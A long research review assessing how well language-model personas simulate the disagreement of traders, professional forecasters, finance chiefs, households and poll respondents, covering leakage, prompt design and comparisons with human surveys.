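A central bank that wants to improve a statement has to compare two drafts for the same day. Correlations across 28 years of conferences don't show that the simulation can tell which draft is better, because the conferences differ in much more than wording. The transcripts also include the journalists' questions and the president's answers, which don't exist when officials draft the statement.

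Collodel had ChatGPT edit transcripts to make them clearer, then ran the simulated traders on the results. The clearer wording reduced disagreement in normal times but not in crises. Collodel's explanation is that traders enter a crisis with such different views that no statement could bring them together. This is reasonable for real traders, but the baseline prompt assigns the simulated ones no prior views. Gemini might instead recognise the date of a crisis and keep disagreement high however clear the text is.

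No market reacted to the edited statements, so these results cannot be checked against real reactions. Collodel acknowledges that the editing model and the simulating model may share blind spots, recommends that professional economists judge the edits, and calls the exercise a proof of concept.

### Does a price range measure disagreement?

A market price is a single number, and it can move a long way without any disagreement among traders. Suppose everyone expects a two-year rate of 2%, then raises that forecast to 2.25% after a new inflation figure the next morning. The price has a range of 25 basis points that day, even though all the traders agree. Now suppose half the traders move from 2% to 1.75% and the other half to 2.25%. Their beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 basis points, but the price might stay at 2% all day as the two halves trade with each other.

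Collodel responds that swap rates contain little credit risk, so their movements mostly reflect expectations about interest rates. Collodel also points out that the simulated spread peaks in the same kinds of episode as survey-based and market-implied measures of disagreement in earlier research. Using the day after the conference also helps, because most of the first jump, when everyone adjusts to the same surprise, should be over by then. But the extra day leaves plenty of time for unrelated news.

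These points make the range a reasonable measure of how unsettled the market was, but they don't separate surprise, uncertainty and disagreement, which probably rise together after a confusing press conference. A model that detected surprises well but couldn't predict who would disagree with whom could produce the same correlations.

Trading volume is arguably a closer proxy for disagreement, since a trade needs a buyer and a seller who both like the price. Oh (2026), in *Discussion of Bhagwat, Cookson, Dim, and Niessner (2026)*, describes a study in which models answered as 216 personas, built from investor demographics and political leanings, and said whether they would buy, hold or sell after reading a headline about a company. The researchers compared the spread of answers with actual trading volume. Volume is an imperfect measure too, because people also trade when they need cash or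 want to rebalance a portfolio.

### Disagreement between companies' models

If ambiguous text makes any set of readers disagree, different language models should also rate it differently, even without personas. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven companies rate 1,946 earnings calls from 2024 on qualities such as sentiment, uncertainty and political risk. On these calls, a company's managers answer analysts' questions about its results. The researchers chose the models in November 2025 for their low cost and gave them all the same prompt at temperature 0.

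The models disagreed a lot. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52 across 13 measures, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the share of specific words, such as names and dates. The models agreed on differences between calls that accounted for only 34% of the variation in scores. Another 33% came from some models giving higher scores overall, and the rest came from models reacting differently to particular calls.

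But the models' disagreement did not predict human disagreement. Calls that the models scored differently were not followed by a wider spread of analysts' forecasts, larger forecast errors, more trading or more volatile returns. A call by the retailer Best Buy suggests why. Managers discussed import tariffs, and OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen gave it zero. Both models mentioned the tariffs in their explanations, but they differed over whether tariffs count as political risk. That is a question about the scoring scale, and an investor would learn nothing about Best Buy from the answer.

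This doesn't contradict the result for ECB conferences, because the two spreads arise in different ways. Collodel asked one model to imagine a divided market, so the spread can reflect that model's view of how divisive the text is. In the earnings-call study, each model gave its own reading and the spread was a by-product. If seven models all rated a call as highly uncertain, the spread of their scores would be close to zero. Boustanifar and Mansouri similarly write that disagreement is what researchers want to measure in persona studies, while in their own study it is a fault in the measuring instrument. The texts also differ, since the ECB transcripts cover one institution across several crises and the earnings calls cover 501 companies in a single year.

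The earnings-call results weaken the idea that models in the ECB study differed because they read the text in different but valid ways. The average of all seven models ranked calls reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. Newer and more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially.

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) reached a different result for individual stocks. When models from different providers disagreed about a stock, trading volume was higher and later returns were lower. This may be partly because investors now consult these models. If one investor asks ChatGPT and another asks a competitor, the investors can end up disagreeing because the models do. The researchers tested for this influence using ChatGPT outages, and the results supported their account. In such a market, simulated disagreement could match human disagreement because the models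 have influenced the investors.

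## Synthetic panels of forecasters and finance chiefs

Market prices can move without anyone disagreeing, so they are only an indirect test of a synthetic panel. Surveys of experts are more direct because they record the number each person gave. Three studies have compared personas with such surveys, and in all three the average persona answered much like the average expert. The spread of the personas' answers ranged from a small fraction of the experts' spread to nearly all of it, and most of that difference seems to come from what the researchers told each persona.

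### Biographies of US forecasters

The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* began in 1968 and is the oldest quarterly survey of its kind in the United States. About 40 economists answer each round. The bank publishes individual forecasts under identification numbers but thanks most participants by name on its website. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used these names to look up each forecaster's degree, university, job, employer, country of origin and social media presence. They put these details into prompts for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and collected forecasts of 23 variables for every quarter from 1999 to 2023.

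Each persona also received the economic data available at the time and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. This information was the same for all personas, so they differed only in their biographies.

Hansen and colleagues explain the design with a simple model of a human forecast:

h_i = f(x, z) + γ(w_i) + e_i.

Here x is public data and z is knowledge that is hard to write down, such as intuition about the economy. The last two terms are forecaster i's personal error, where γ(w_i) is the part that follows from the biography w_i and e_i is everything else. The language model receives x, w_i, and last quarter's median as a substitute for z, but nothing about e_i.

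That omission limits how much the personas can disagree. Even if a model had learned γ perfectly, its personas would differ only because of their biographies and sampling noise. If biographies explain a share R² of the variance among people, the disagreement ratio without noise is √R². Among Vanguard's investors, demographics explained 2% to 7% of the lasting differences in beliefs, which would give a ratio between 0.14 and 0.26. A forecaster's degree and employer may be more informative than an investor's age and wealth, but they would have to explain 56% of the variance to raise the ratio to 0.75.

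The panel's median forecasts were often slightly more accurate than the human ones. For unemployment four quarters ahead, the synthetic median's typical error was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for the human median. For real GDP, the synthetic median was closer to the outcome in 63% to 75% of quarters, depending on the forecast horizon. It was less accurate than the human median for inflation one quarter ahead.

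GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023, so they may include nearly all of these outcomes. To check whether the model was reproducing them, Hansen and colleagues prompted it to recall the actual values without giving it any data. The errors in the recalled values averaged about 17 times those in its forecasts for the current quarter, and they concluded that it was forecasting rather than recalling the outcomes.

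The average is misleading, though, because most of it comes from GDP and its components, which the survey records in billions of dollars. The recall error was 9% smaller than the forecast error for the three-month Treasury bill rate, 28% smaller for the ten-year rate, and only 3% larger for unemployment. Leakage therefore remains a plausible explanation for some of the panel's accuracy on interest rates and unemployment.

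A test on 2024, which comes after the model's training data, gave mixed results, and the human median was often more accurate. The test covers only four quarters. Several of the model's current-quarter errors, including the one for consumer spending, are exactly zero, which looks more like a data problem than good forecasting.

### Did the US personas disagree enough?

Hansen and colleagues have made different claims about how well the panel reproduces the spread of human forecasts. In one summary, they list cross-sectional dispersion among the properties of the human survey that the panel replicates, and in a January 2025 abstract they wrote that the forecasts align closely with the human distribution. Their February 2025 draft is more cautious and reports statistically significant gaps for most variables. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the personas' standard deviation was 0.15 percentage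 points below the human one for unemployment and 0.57 percentage points above it for consumer price inflation.

These figures appear to pool all 25 years, so they mix disagreement with changes over time. The extra spread in inflation could come entirely from movements in the panel's median, which followed the business cycle more closely than the human median did.

Some of the spread also looks like a unit error. Housing starts averaged 1.3, measured in millions, yet the personas' standard deviation was about 58 higher than the humans'. If roughly one answer in 500 were in thousands, that alone would produce almost exactly this gap.

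Plots of single quarters are more informative. In the third quarter of 2008, the two panels' one-quarter-ahead forecasts of unemployment and GDP had nearly the same distribution, but their inflation forecasts did not. In the second quarter of 2020, the panels differed on both inflation and unemployment. Hansen and colleagues saw no clear pattern in whether the match improves or worsens in uncertain times. In these plots, the distributions match only for some variables and quarters, although Graham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that simulated forecasts replicate key features of the human distribution.

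Hansen and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt one at a time, without restoring the earlier ones. Removing the biographies raised errors by an average of 14% for the current quarter and 6% four quarters ahead, and most of the changes for single variables were not statistically significant. Removing the economic data as well brought the increases to 31% and 6%. Once the past medians were also removed, errors were 8.9 and 2.5 times their original size. The past medians look like by far the most valuable input, but the experiment didn't test removing them while keeping the economic data. A model with current data and no medians might have done much better.

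Paredes (2025), in a conference discussion also titled *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, asked whether the biographies capture meaningful differences between forecasters or add a structured bias, and whether the spread can be interpreted. The ablation can't resolve either question because it reports only the error of the panel's median. Biographies that pushed half the personas' forecasts up and half down by the same amount would widen the spread without moving the median.

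### A European panel of 2,368

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, ran a larger version with the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They had GPT-4o answer 50 quarterly rounds, from early 2013 to mid-2025, as 2,368 economists. The human panel averages fewer than 60 people per round.

Their biographies came from Persona Hub, a public collection of about 370 million descriptions. They kept descriptions that mentioned monetary policy, removed near-duplicates, and had a smaller model check that each one concerned Europe, showed expertise and was neutral. A biography failed the neutrality check if it described someone as "skeptical of" or "optimistic about" something. This removed many of the personas most likely to disagree. One rejected economist was optimistic about US growth and worried about European deflation, views that might have affected a forecast.

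Every persona then received the latest data, the ECB's most recent policy statement and the previous round's median forecasts. The table shows the standard deviation within each panel in a typical round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Personas | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.18 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 | 0.04 |
| GDP growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.22 |
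| GDP growth, long term | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.06 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.04 |

A panel would have a standard deviation of 0.030 if 90% of its members forecast 2.0% and the other 10% forecast 2.1%. For most of the forecasts, the middle half of the personas gave the same number in a typical round.

The personas also disagreed least about the long term, while the experts disagreed more about it than about the current year. Patton and Timmermann's forecasters likewise disagreed more at longer horizons. The prompt probably explains the personas' pattern. In January 2013, for example, it included the previous median for 2017 inflation, 2.0%, and a persona with no particular view of 2017 had little reason to give a different number.

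According to *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), more than half of the forecasters in the European survey do not take part regularly, so the measured human spread can change just because someone with unusual views joins or leaves. This makes rounds harder to compare, but it can't explain why the human spread is typically at least four times as wide as the personas'.

The two panels were similarly accurate. Their typical errors were identical in seven of 16 comparisons covering 2013 to 2023. GPT-4o was more accurate on GDP growth two years ahead and less accurate on current-year unemployment. In the six rounds after its training data ended, it was less accurate on current-year inflation but more accurate on the following year's inflation.

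Iadisernia and Camassa also ran the prompt 100 times per round without a biography. The typical error changed by 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect of biographies was also small in the US study, though they describe their result as partly at odds with it.

This ablation also measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the biographies affected disagreement. The same 100 runs, made at a temperature of 1, could show this. If the forecasts from the 100 identical prompts also had a standard deviation of about 0.03 for current-year inflation, the biographies added nothing to the spread.

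### Finance chiefs with a track record

Graham and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer as the finance chief behind each of 6,075 survey responses. Unlike in the other panels, the prompt included up to 12 of the person's own survey answers from the previous three years, if there were any, and their average. It also included the model's earlier forecasts for that person and up to 12 facts about the executive and the company, such as its industry, revenue and headquarters. The model could also search the web.

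The question was how optimistic the executive felt about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. One sample prompt, dated February 2024, included the executive's answers for three quarters of 2023 (55, 58 and 60) and the model's forecasts for those quarters (54.3, 56.7 and 59.0). The instructions were to treat past answers as "a strong prior" and to depart from the person's pattern only if new information clearly contradicted it.

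The overall disagreement ratio of 0.75 combines a ratio of 0.26 for first-time respondents with one of 0.90 for people whose earlier answers were in the prompt. About 37% of the responses came from first-time respondents, and a larger share would have lowered the overall ratio. In the charts for two of the quarters, first-time respondents' scores form a narrow horizontal band, while everyone else's are more spread out.

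Very little of the spread was sampling noise. Graham and colleagues ran each prompt three times and averaged the results, and the standard deviation across the three runs averaged 2.2 points.

The model's scores also predicted individual answers better when it had more history to work with.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Human variation explained | Change in the executive's answer per point of model score |
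|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.37 |
| One to three | 33% | 0.60 |
| More than three | 49% | 0.74 |

These figures pool all the quarters, which makes the 10% for first-timers look more impressive than it is. Together with the slope of 0.37, the 10% implies a pooled disagreement ratio of about 0.86, far above the 0.26 within a quarter. On these numbers, more than 90% of the variance among first-time personas comes from the date. Their scores probably followed the general rise and fall in optimism but did little to identify which executives were gloomier than their peers.

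Company facts seem to help too. The scores explained 32% of the variation when the prompt contained at least ten facts and 21% when it contained fewer. But this comparison is between different people in different years, and long histories are more common in later quarters. A test that removed inputs from the prompts provides better evidence, and it also showed that the person's own history mattered most.

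In the median quarter, the scores explained about 21% of the variation among executives, but the figure ranged from almost nothing in a few early quarters to 92% in the second quarter of 2022. The scores fit executives' optimism about their own companies about as well as they fit the main question, but they were more weakly related to expected revenue growth.

### Safeguards against leakage

Duke University's agreement with OpenAI bars the company from training on the unpublished survey answers. Graham and colleagues included only answers from before each survey date. They also processed the quarters in order, so the model's earlier forecasts could not draw on later answers.

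Web search is a weaker point, because the model was only told to ignore anything published after the survey date. Graham and colleagues therefore ran the prompts with search turned off. They also repeated the study with Gemma 4, an open Google model that ran on a university computer without web access. A one-point difference in Gemma's score corresponded to a 0.57-point difference in the executive's answer, the same as for GPT-5.4. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on web search or on one company's model. The work is also easier to repeat with Gemma because its weights are fixed, whereas OpenAI can change the model behind the name "gpt-5.4" without notice.

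Hindsight about the economy is still possible with both models, but it would affect the panel's average most. Knowing that 2009 was a bad year doesn't reveal which of two finance chiefs was more pessimistic, although knowing how their companies fared might.

### Why the spreads differ

Newer models do not seem to be the main reason. GPT-5.4 had a ratio of 0.26 without a history, close to GPT-4o's 0.18 to 0.24 on current-year forecasts. The comparison is loose because the surveys contain different questions, but it suggests that a more recent model given only a description still produces too little disagreement.

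A better explanation is that the prompts contained different past forecasts. Suppose a model puts 80% of the weight on a number in its prompt and 20% on everything else. If every persona's prompt contains the same panel median, the differences between personas shrink to a fifth of their size. If each prompt instead contains the past answer of the person being simulated, and everything else is the same for all personas, the panel keeps 80% of the spread in those past answers. The same tendency can therefore produce a ratio near 0.2 in one study and near 0.8 in another. Real forecasters can also read the last published median, but they evidently give it less weight.

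The rest of the prompt did little to make the personas differ. A biography that mentions an interest in exchange rates or a doctorate from a certain university doesn't indicate whether the person expects high inflation. The prompts for the two panels of forecasters also lacked an instruction to give a range of views, which the prompt for Collodel's traders included.

Inflation has a published value and a well-known consensus, which give every persona an obvious number to start from, but an optimism score has no such reference point. Two finance chiefs with the same view of the economy might answer 60 and 80 because they use the scale differently. Graham and colleagues prompt the model to learn this habit from each person's history. That makes sense for predicting the person's next answer, but some of the spread the model reproduced may reflect how people use the scale rather than what they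 think of the economy. The weaker result for revenue growth, which has a natural unit, fits this explanation, though growth may also be harder to predict.

### How much of the spread is copied?

A program could produce a realistic spread by repeating what people said before. To see how well this might work, suppose that half the variance in executives' answers reflects lasting differences between them, and the other half is temporary and unrelated from one survey to the next. For comparison, the respondent's identity explained 47.5% of the variance in Vanguard investors' expected stock returns. Under these assumptions, three simple rules would perform as follows.

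| Rule | Disagreement ratio | Human variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last answer | 1.00 | 25% |
| Average the last three answers | 0.82 | 38% |
| Average the last twelve answers | 0.74 | 46% |

GPT-5.4 came close to these figures, with a ratio of 0.90 and 33% to 49% of variation explained for people with a history. The comparison is rough because the published percentages also include changes over time. Still, it shows that a model could reach a ratio near 1 without understanding the executives. The rule with the most realistic spread is also the worst at predicting individuals, because it copies a person's temporary mood from last quarter along with their usual level.

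Graham and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 was just repeating each executive's answer from the previous survey by controlling for that answer. Among the 1,980 responses with a previous answer, a model score one point higher was still associated with an executive's answer 0.52 points higher. So GPT-5.4 was not just repeating the last answer, but it could have been averaging several. An average of twelve answers is a better guide to someone's usual level than the latest one alone.

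Removing each firm's average and each quarter's average deals with much of this problem. With the last answer still in the regression, the slope falls to 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.12. In a larger sample, which uses the most recent answer from any earlier quarter, the slope is 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.07.

This is the best evidence that the model adds information beyond the history, though the contribution is modest. When a score is ten points higher than the firm, the quarter and the last answer would suggest, the person's answer tends to be only three points higher. Some of that could still come from the history, because an average of recent answers follows slow changes in a person's mood that a single average for the firm misses.

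Copying is harmless if the aim is to fill in a survey that a regular respondent missed. It is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to know why executives disagree, because the simulated disagreement comes from the survey history, which doesn't explain it. Copying also makes the panel depend on the human survey. Graham and colleagues expect the simulated answers to get worse if executives stop responding, and they warn that results for companies with no survey history may be unreliable.

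The US forecasters' survey would allow a cleaner test, because the Philadelphia Fed publishes each anonymous forecaster's answers over time. A researcher could give some personas an individual forecaster's past forecasts, give others only the panel's median, and compare both groups with a simple average of the same past forecasts. If the personas with individual histories predicted who would change their forecast, and in which direction, no better than the average did, the language model would be adding very little.

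## Synthetic households and the updating of beliefs

Households disagree about inflation far more than professional forecasters do. Every month, the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks about 1,300 Americans how much they expect prices to rise over the next year. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, summarises the answers from 2013 to 2024. The median was 3.5%, but a tenth of the answers were −1% or lower and another tenth were 15% or higher. The standard deviation was 11.2 percentage points, nearly 70 times the European experts' figure for current-year inflation. Rillo calculated it after capping the most extreme 1% of answers at each end, including a forecast of 11,200%.

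Some of this spread must be confusion or guesswork, and a realistic panel would have to reproduce that too. Even the average household forecast differs between surveys. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) describes a large gap between the New York Fed's survey and the Michigan survey, which has shown much higher expectations since the recent surge in inflation. The article sides with the Michigan survey. A panel that matches one survey's average may therefore not match the other's.

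### How much do simulated households disagree?

Ami Dalloul and a co-author had Llama 3 answer the New York Fed's 2020 survey as American households, and the co-author describes the result in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026). The model came within a percentage point of the human median of about 3%, but 95% of its answers fell within a two-point range, while people's answers ran from about −25% to +27%. The human range includes every answer and the model's leaves out 5%, but people's answers also vary more than the model's in Rillo's figures, where the middle 80% of people span 16 points.

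Rillo simulated a panel by having Llama 3 8B answer 13 monthly surveys as 200 personas with the demographics of real respondents. Most prompts included a randomly chosen news article from the persona's area. The personas' average inflation forecast followed the human average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for house prices. The table shows how much of the variation in individual forecasts came from the date and how much from the respondent.

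| Forecast | Explained by | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Date | 1.8% | 36.9% |
| Inflation | Respondent | 47.2% | 6.0% |
| House prices | Date | 3.0% | 63.8% |
| House prices | Respondent | 52.3% | 3.1% |

People who expect high inflation one month tend to expect it the next, but the personas had almost no lasting views of this kind. Even if they had none, chance differences between their 13-month averages would account for about 5% of the variation in inflation forecasts and 3% in house price forecasts, close to the shares Rillo found. Rillo got similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

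The personas also understated the differences between demographic groups by a factor of about ten. Men in the human survey expected inflation to be 2.07 points lower than women did, after allowing for age, education and income. The gap among personas was 0.20 points. People with a college degree expected 3.63 points less inflation than the least educated group, while a degree made no difference to the personas' expectations.

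Demographics explained only 4.1% of the variation in people's inflation forecasts, so personas that reproduced every demographic gap exactly but differed in no other way would still have a disagreement ratio of only about 0.2 (√0.041).

*Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a British study, found more realistic group patterns. It used an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation. The simulated answers reproduced differences by income, housing tenure and social class and, like people's answers, were especially sensitive to food prices. But the model's responses to the components of inflation had unexplained kinks, so they did not seem to follow a consistent account of how the components add up.

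The spread may be narrow because models have memorized published inflation figures and give every persona nearly the same number. Rillo's panel included three months after Llama's training cutoff, and the personas' answers still barely differed in those months. This is evidence against pure memorization, though the model may have started from the latest figures in its training data.

### Information experiments

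A single survey can't show how people respond to news. In an information experiment, researchers ask for a belief, supply a fact and ask again. The revision is the second answer minus the first. People may also change their answers just because they were asked twice, so a control group receives no fact, or an irrelevant one. The effect of the information is the difference between the two groups' average revisions.

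Such experiments can reproduce the average human response even if the simulated population is far too uniform. Suppose three people expect inflation of 1%, 5% and 15%, learn that the central bank's target is 2%, and move halfway towards it. Their revisions are +0.5, −1.5 and −6.5 points, an average of −2.5. Three personas that all start at the human average of 7% and also move halfway would each revise by −2.5 points. The personas match the average revision but show none of the human disagreement before or after the news.

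*Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025; since published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*) reports an information experiment on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The 7,580 personas had the demographics of people in the New York Fed's survey. After the personas stated their initial expectations, Zarifhonarvar split them at random into ten groups. One group received no information, and another was told the size of the US population. The others received facts about interest rates, inflation or mortgages, in some cases with official forecasts.

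Inflation forecasts moved the personas' expectations, but by different amounts in different models. The commercial models generally produced less disagreement than the open ones. Some models also predicted more inflation than occurred, as households tend to do.

In another test, personas described as Republicans predicted higher inflation than those described as Democrats when a Democrat was president, as in human surveys. Zarifhonarvar stresses that the resemblance to people is qualitative and that the sizes of the effects differ.

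Models whose training data covered more of the recent high inflation tended to forecast higher inflation. Zarifhonarvar compares this to how people's experiences shape their expectations. But all the personas run on one model share the same training data, so this mostly raises or lowers the whole panel's forecasts and doesn't give a 60-year-old persona different memories from a 30-year-old one.

Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, offer the strongest evidence for simulated information experiments. They report treatment effects comparable to those in a human experiment on inflation expectations, at a thousandth of the cost. They then extended the experiment from ten survey waves between 2018 and 2023 to more than 50, going back to 1990.

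Most of the added waves have no human answers from this experiment, so the extension depends on the model ignoring what happened later. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking about major events after the supposed survey date, and the model reported no knowledge of them. Rillo tried a similar check with a small Qwen model playing a man in June 2010. Asked whether Donald Trump had been elected president, it answered "no", but its written reasoning included the fact that Trump won in 2016. The model followed the instruction but still had the knowledge, which could influence a forecast.

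### Giving personas real starting beliefs

In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) built more elaborate personas. Their simulated households combine personal characteristics, earlier expectations taken from surveys, and posts from the social network X. Each also has one of five confidence levels. The researchers prompt confident personas to rely on their earlier expectations and unconfident ones to give more weight to other information. This gives each persona a prior and a rough instruction for k in the updating rule.

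They used a large Qwen3 reasoning model to simulate three human studies:

- In the first, households and experts predicted how shocks such as a $30 rise in the oil price would affect inflation and unemployment.
- In the second, homeowners and renters received a forecast that house prices would grow by either 2% or 6% a year.
- The third used people's answers to the 2024 Michigan survey to predict the spread of answers in 2025.

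The personas reproduced some important differences between groups. For example, most simulated renters thought faster growth in house prices would leave them worse off, while most simulated homeowners expected to be better off or unaffected. But in all three studies, the personas' answers and reasons were more alike than those of the human respondents.

Lin and colleagues compared personas with people by dividing the answers into ranges and correlating the share of people in each range with the share of personas. The correlations were mostly around 0.8. But this correlation can be high even when personas' answers vary much less than people's. Suppose the shares in five equally spaced ranges are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for people, and 0%, 10%, 80%, 10% and 0% for personas. The correlation is 0.96, but the disagreement ratio is only 0.41.

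They also removed each ingredient in turn. Removing the earlier expectations worsened the distributions far more than removing the personal characteristics or the social media posts, which mainly affected the personas' explanations. A 2026 revision, *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations in Survey Experiments with LLM-based Economic Agents*, also describes priors as crucial for matching the human distributions.

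If a simulation's accuracy comes mostly from earlier answers, the simulation should at least predict better than a program that repeats them. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with such a program. The prompts contained a household's past answers, its demographics and recent economic data. Most of the models predicted numerical answers, such as spending, earnings and expected inflation, more accurately than the program did, and Fable 5.1's errors were 12% smaller than the program's.

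None of the models did better than simply repeating a person's previous answer when predicting the probabilities that people assign to events, such as inflation falling within a given range. On four of these five tasks, about 27% of the human answers were exactly the same as the person's previous answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than repetition when people had changed their minds, but this gain was smaller than the loss from predicting changes for people who hadn't.

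The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people respond to new circumstances. When households were asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate, the median answer was 5%, while three of the leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

### Simulating 391 people one by one

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of belief updating, reported in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They recruited 391 people in the UK and asked about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Half the participants saw a statement that argued the opposite.

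Six models then simulated each participant. The prompt contained the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial rating, along with the same statement and comments. The table compares the final ratings across all 1,173 person-topic pairs.

| Model | Average difference (human minus model) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
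| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. The other five models passed this test, but it is a weak one because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had the smallest average difference but the second-largest error for individuals. Biases on separate topics also cancelled out when the researchers combined them.

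Gemini's errors depended on the wording of the statement. After reading the comments, its personas lowered their support for basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favored it and by 0.05 when the statement opposed it. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36. Gemini's change was too large in the first case and too small in the second, so the errors partly offset each other and brought its overall average closer to the human one.

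All six models produced a distribution of final ratings that differed significantly from the human one. Most gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. This is a poor result because the models had everyone's initial rating and the human distribution changed little overall, so repeating the initial ratings would have come fairly close. The main results don't compare the models' individual errors with the errors from repeating those ratings.

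People were more likely than the models to leave their rating unchanged, but those who changed it tended to change it by more. In the updating rule, this would mean a k of zero for many people and a large k for a few. The models made many small changes. Their average change was only slightly larger than the human average, so comparing averages would miss this difference.

The models also failed to predict which comments a person would find convincing. The average correlation between a model's ranking of the comments and the matching person's was between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed about which comments were best, while each model tended to favour the same ones whichever persona it was given. The personas therefore lacked a source of disagreement unrelated to starting beliefs, since two people can read the same comments and find different ones persuasive.

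Pohl and colleagues then withheld the initial ratings and had the models predict them from the rest of each person's profile. All six models predicted the wrong distribution, again with too few strong opinions. When the models updated from these predictions, all six also got the average final rating wrong by a statistically significant amount.

The bias towards neutral answers may partly be sensible guessing, since someone's age, job and personality reveal little about their view of penalty shootouts.

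By contrast, demographics and personality scores contributed little once the model had the initial rating. Removing them from the prompts of three models had no consistent effect on the average difference. They also poorly predicted how people's own ratings changed, so the models had little to learn from them.

### Simulating a prior and simulating an update

These experiments separate two tasks that a single survey question combines. A model has to infer a particular person's prior beliefs and predict how that person will update them in response to new information. It could be good at either task and bad at the other.

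Getting the prior right is mostly a matter of having enough information about the person, and asking them supplies much of it. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, one rating on a five-point scale helped more than a full demographic profile and a personality test.

Models given people's real earlier beliefs still changed them too often, both in this experiment and on HouseholdBench's probability questions. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models to repeat an earlier study of social networks. The models failed to match people's initial beliefs and then moved too far towards the views of those around them.

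In the updating rule, the weights on the prior and the signal should add up to one. Wang and Liu estimated these weights for simulated households and chief executives in *Bridging Expectation Signals* and found that they didn't add up to one. If both weights were 0.4, for example, a household that expected 3% inflation and read a report of 3% would lower its forecast to 2.4%.

A researcher can test the two tasks separately by running the simulation once with people's real priors and once without them. If only the first version works, the model can't stand in for a population that nobody has surveyed. It might still help a central bank test draft announcements, as long as the bank first asks real people for their forecasts.

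## Opinion polls and copies of real individuals

Fewer people now respond to surveys, and small groups are especially hard to reach. Pollsters would therefore find it very useful to build a panel of AI personas from facts such as age, race and party alone, without having to ask people about their earlier beliefs. Researchers call this silicon sampling. The research notes *synthetic respondents* trace the term to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and concluded that its answers reproduced both the overall average and the opinions of subgroups.

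Two replies, also based on now-obsolete models, were less favourable. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on questions from US opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group only modestly improved the match with that group's answers. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play different Americans and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of real people, but individual ratings varied less.

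Bisbee and colleagues also found that the model's answers showed the wrong links between people's characteristics and their opinions, and that results changed as OpenAI updated the model. Even so, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) reports that later papers have generally cited the Bisbee study as an example of how well models reproduce average opinion.

### Party stereotypes and small groups

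Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a US survey of opinions on many policies. Larger models were generally more accurate, but accuracy wasn't improving fast enough across model generations to suggest the remaining errors would soon disappear.

On every issue, the models relied heavily on the respondent's party and much less on other characteristics. They were considerably less accurate for rare combinations such as Black Republicans, likely in part because a model that relies mostly on party will give a Black Republican the typical Republican's answers. This inaccuracy undermines one of the main arguments for silicon sampling, that it could supply opinions from people whom surveys struggle to reach.

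Pollsters already estimate opinion in small groups with a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. They fit a statistical model to a survey, use data from larger groups to inform the estimates for smaller ones, and weight the predictions by each group's share of the population. A synthetic panel is worth using only if it does better than this method.

Shor and colleagues also rearranged the facts in the prompt without changing their content or wording, and some estimates of overall opinion moved by ten percentage points or more. A pollster couldn't use such a panel to detect a five-point change in opinion unless the order stayed fixed and its effect was the same in every poll.

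### Pew's test of digital twins

In May 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported that in its own research and that of others, AI estimates tended to stereotype groups, were worse at representing Republican views than Democratic ones, and understated how much the public disagrees.

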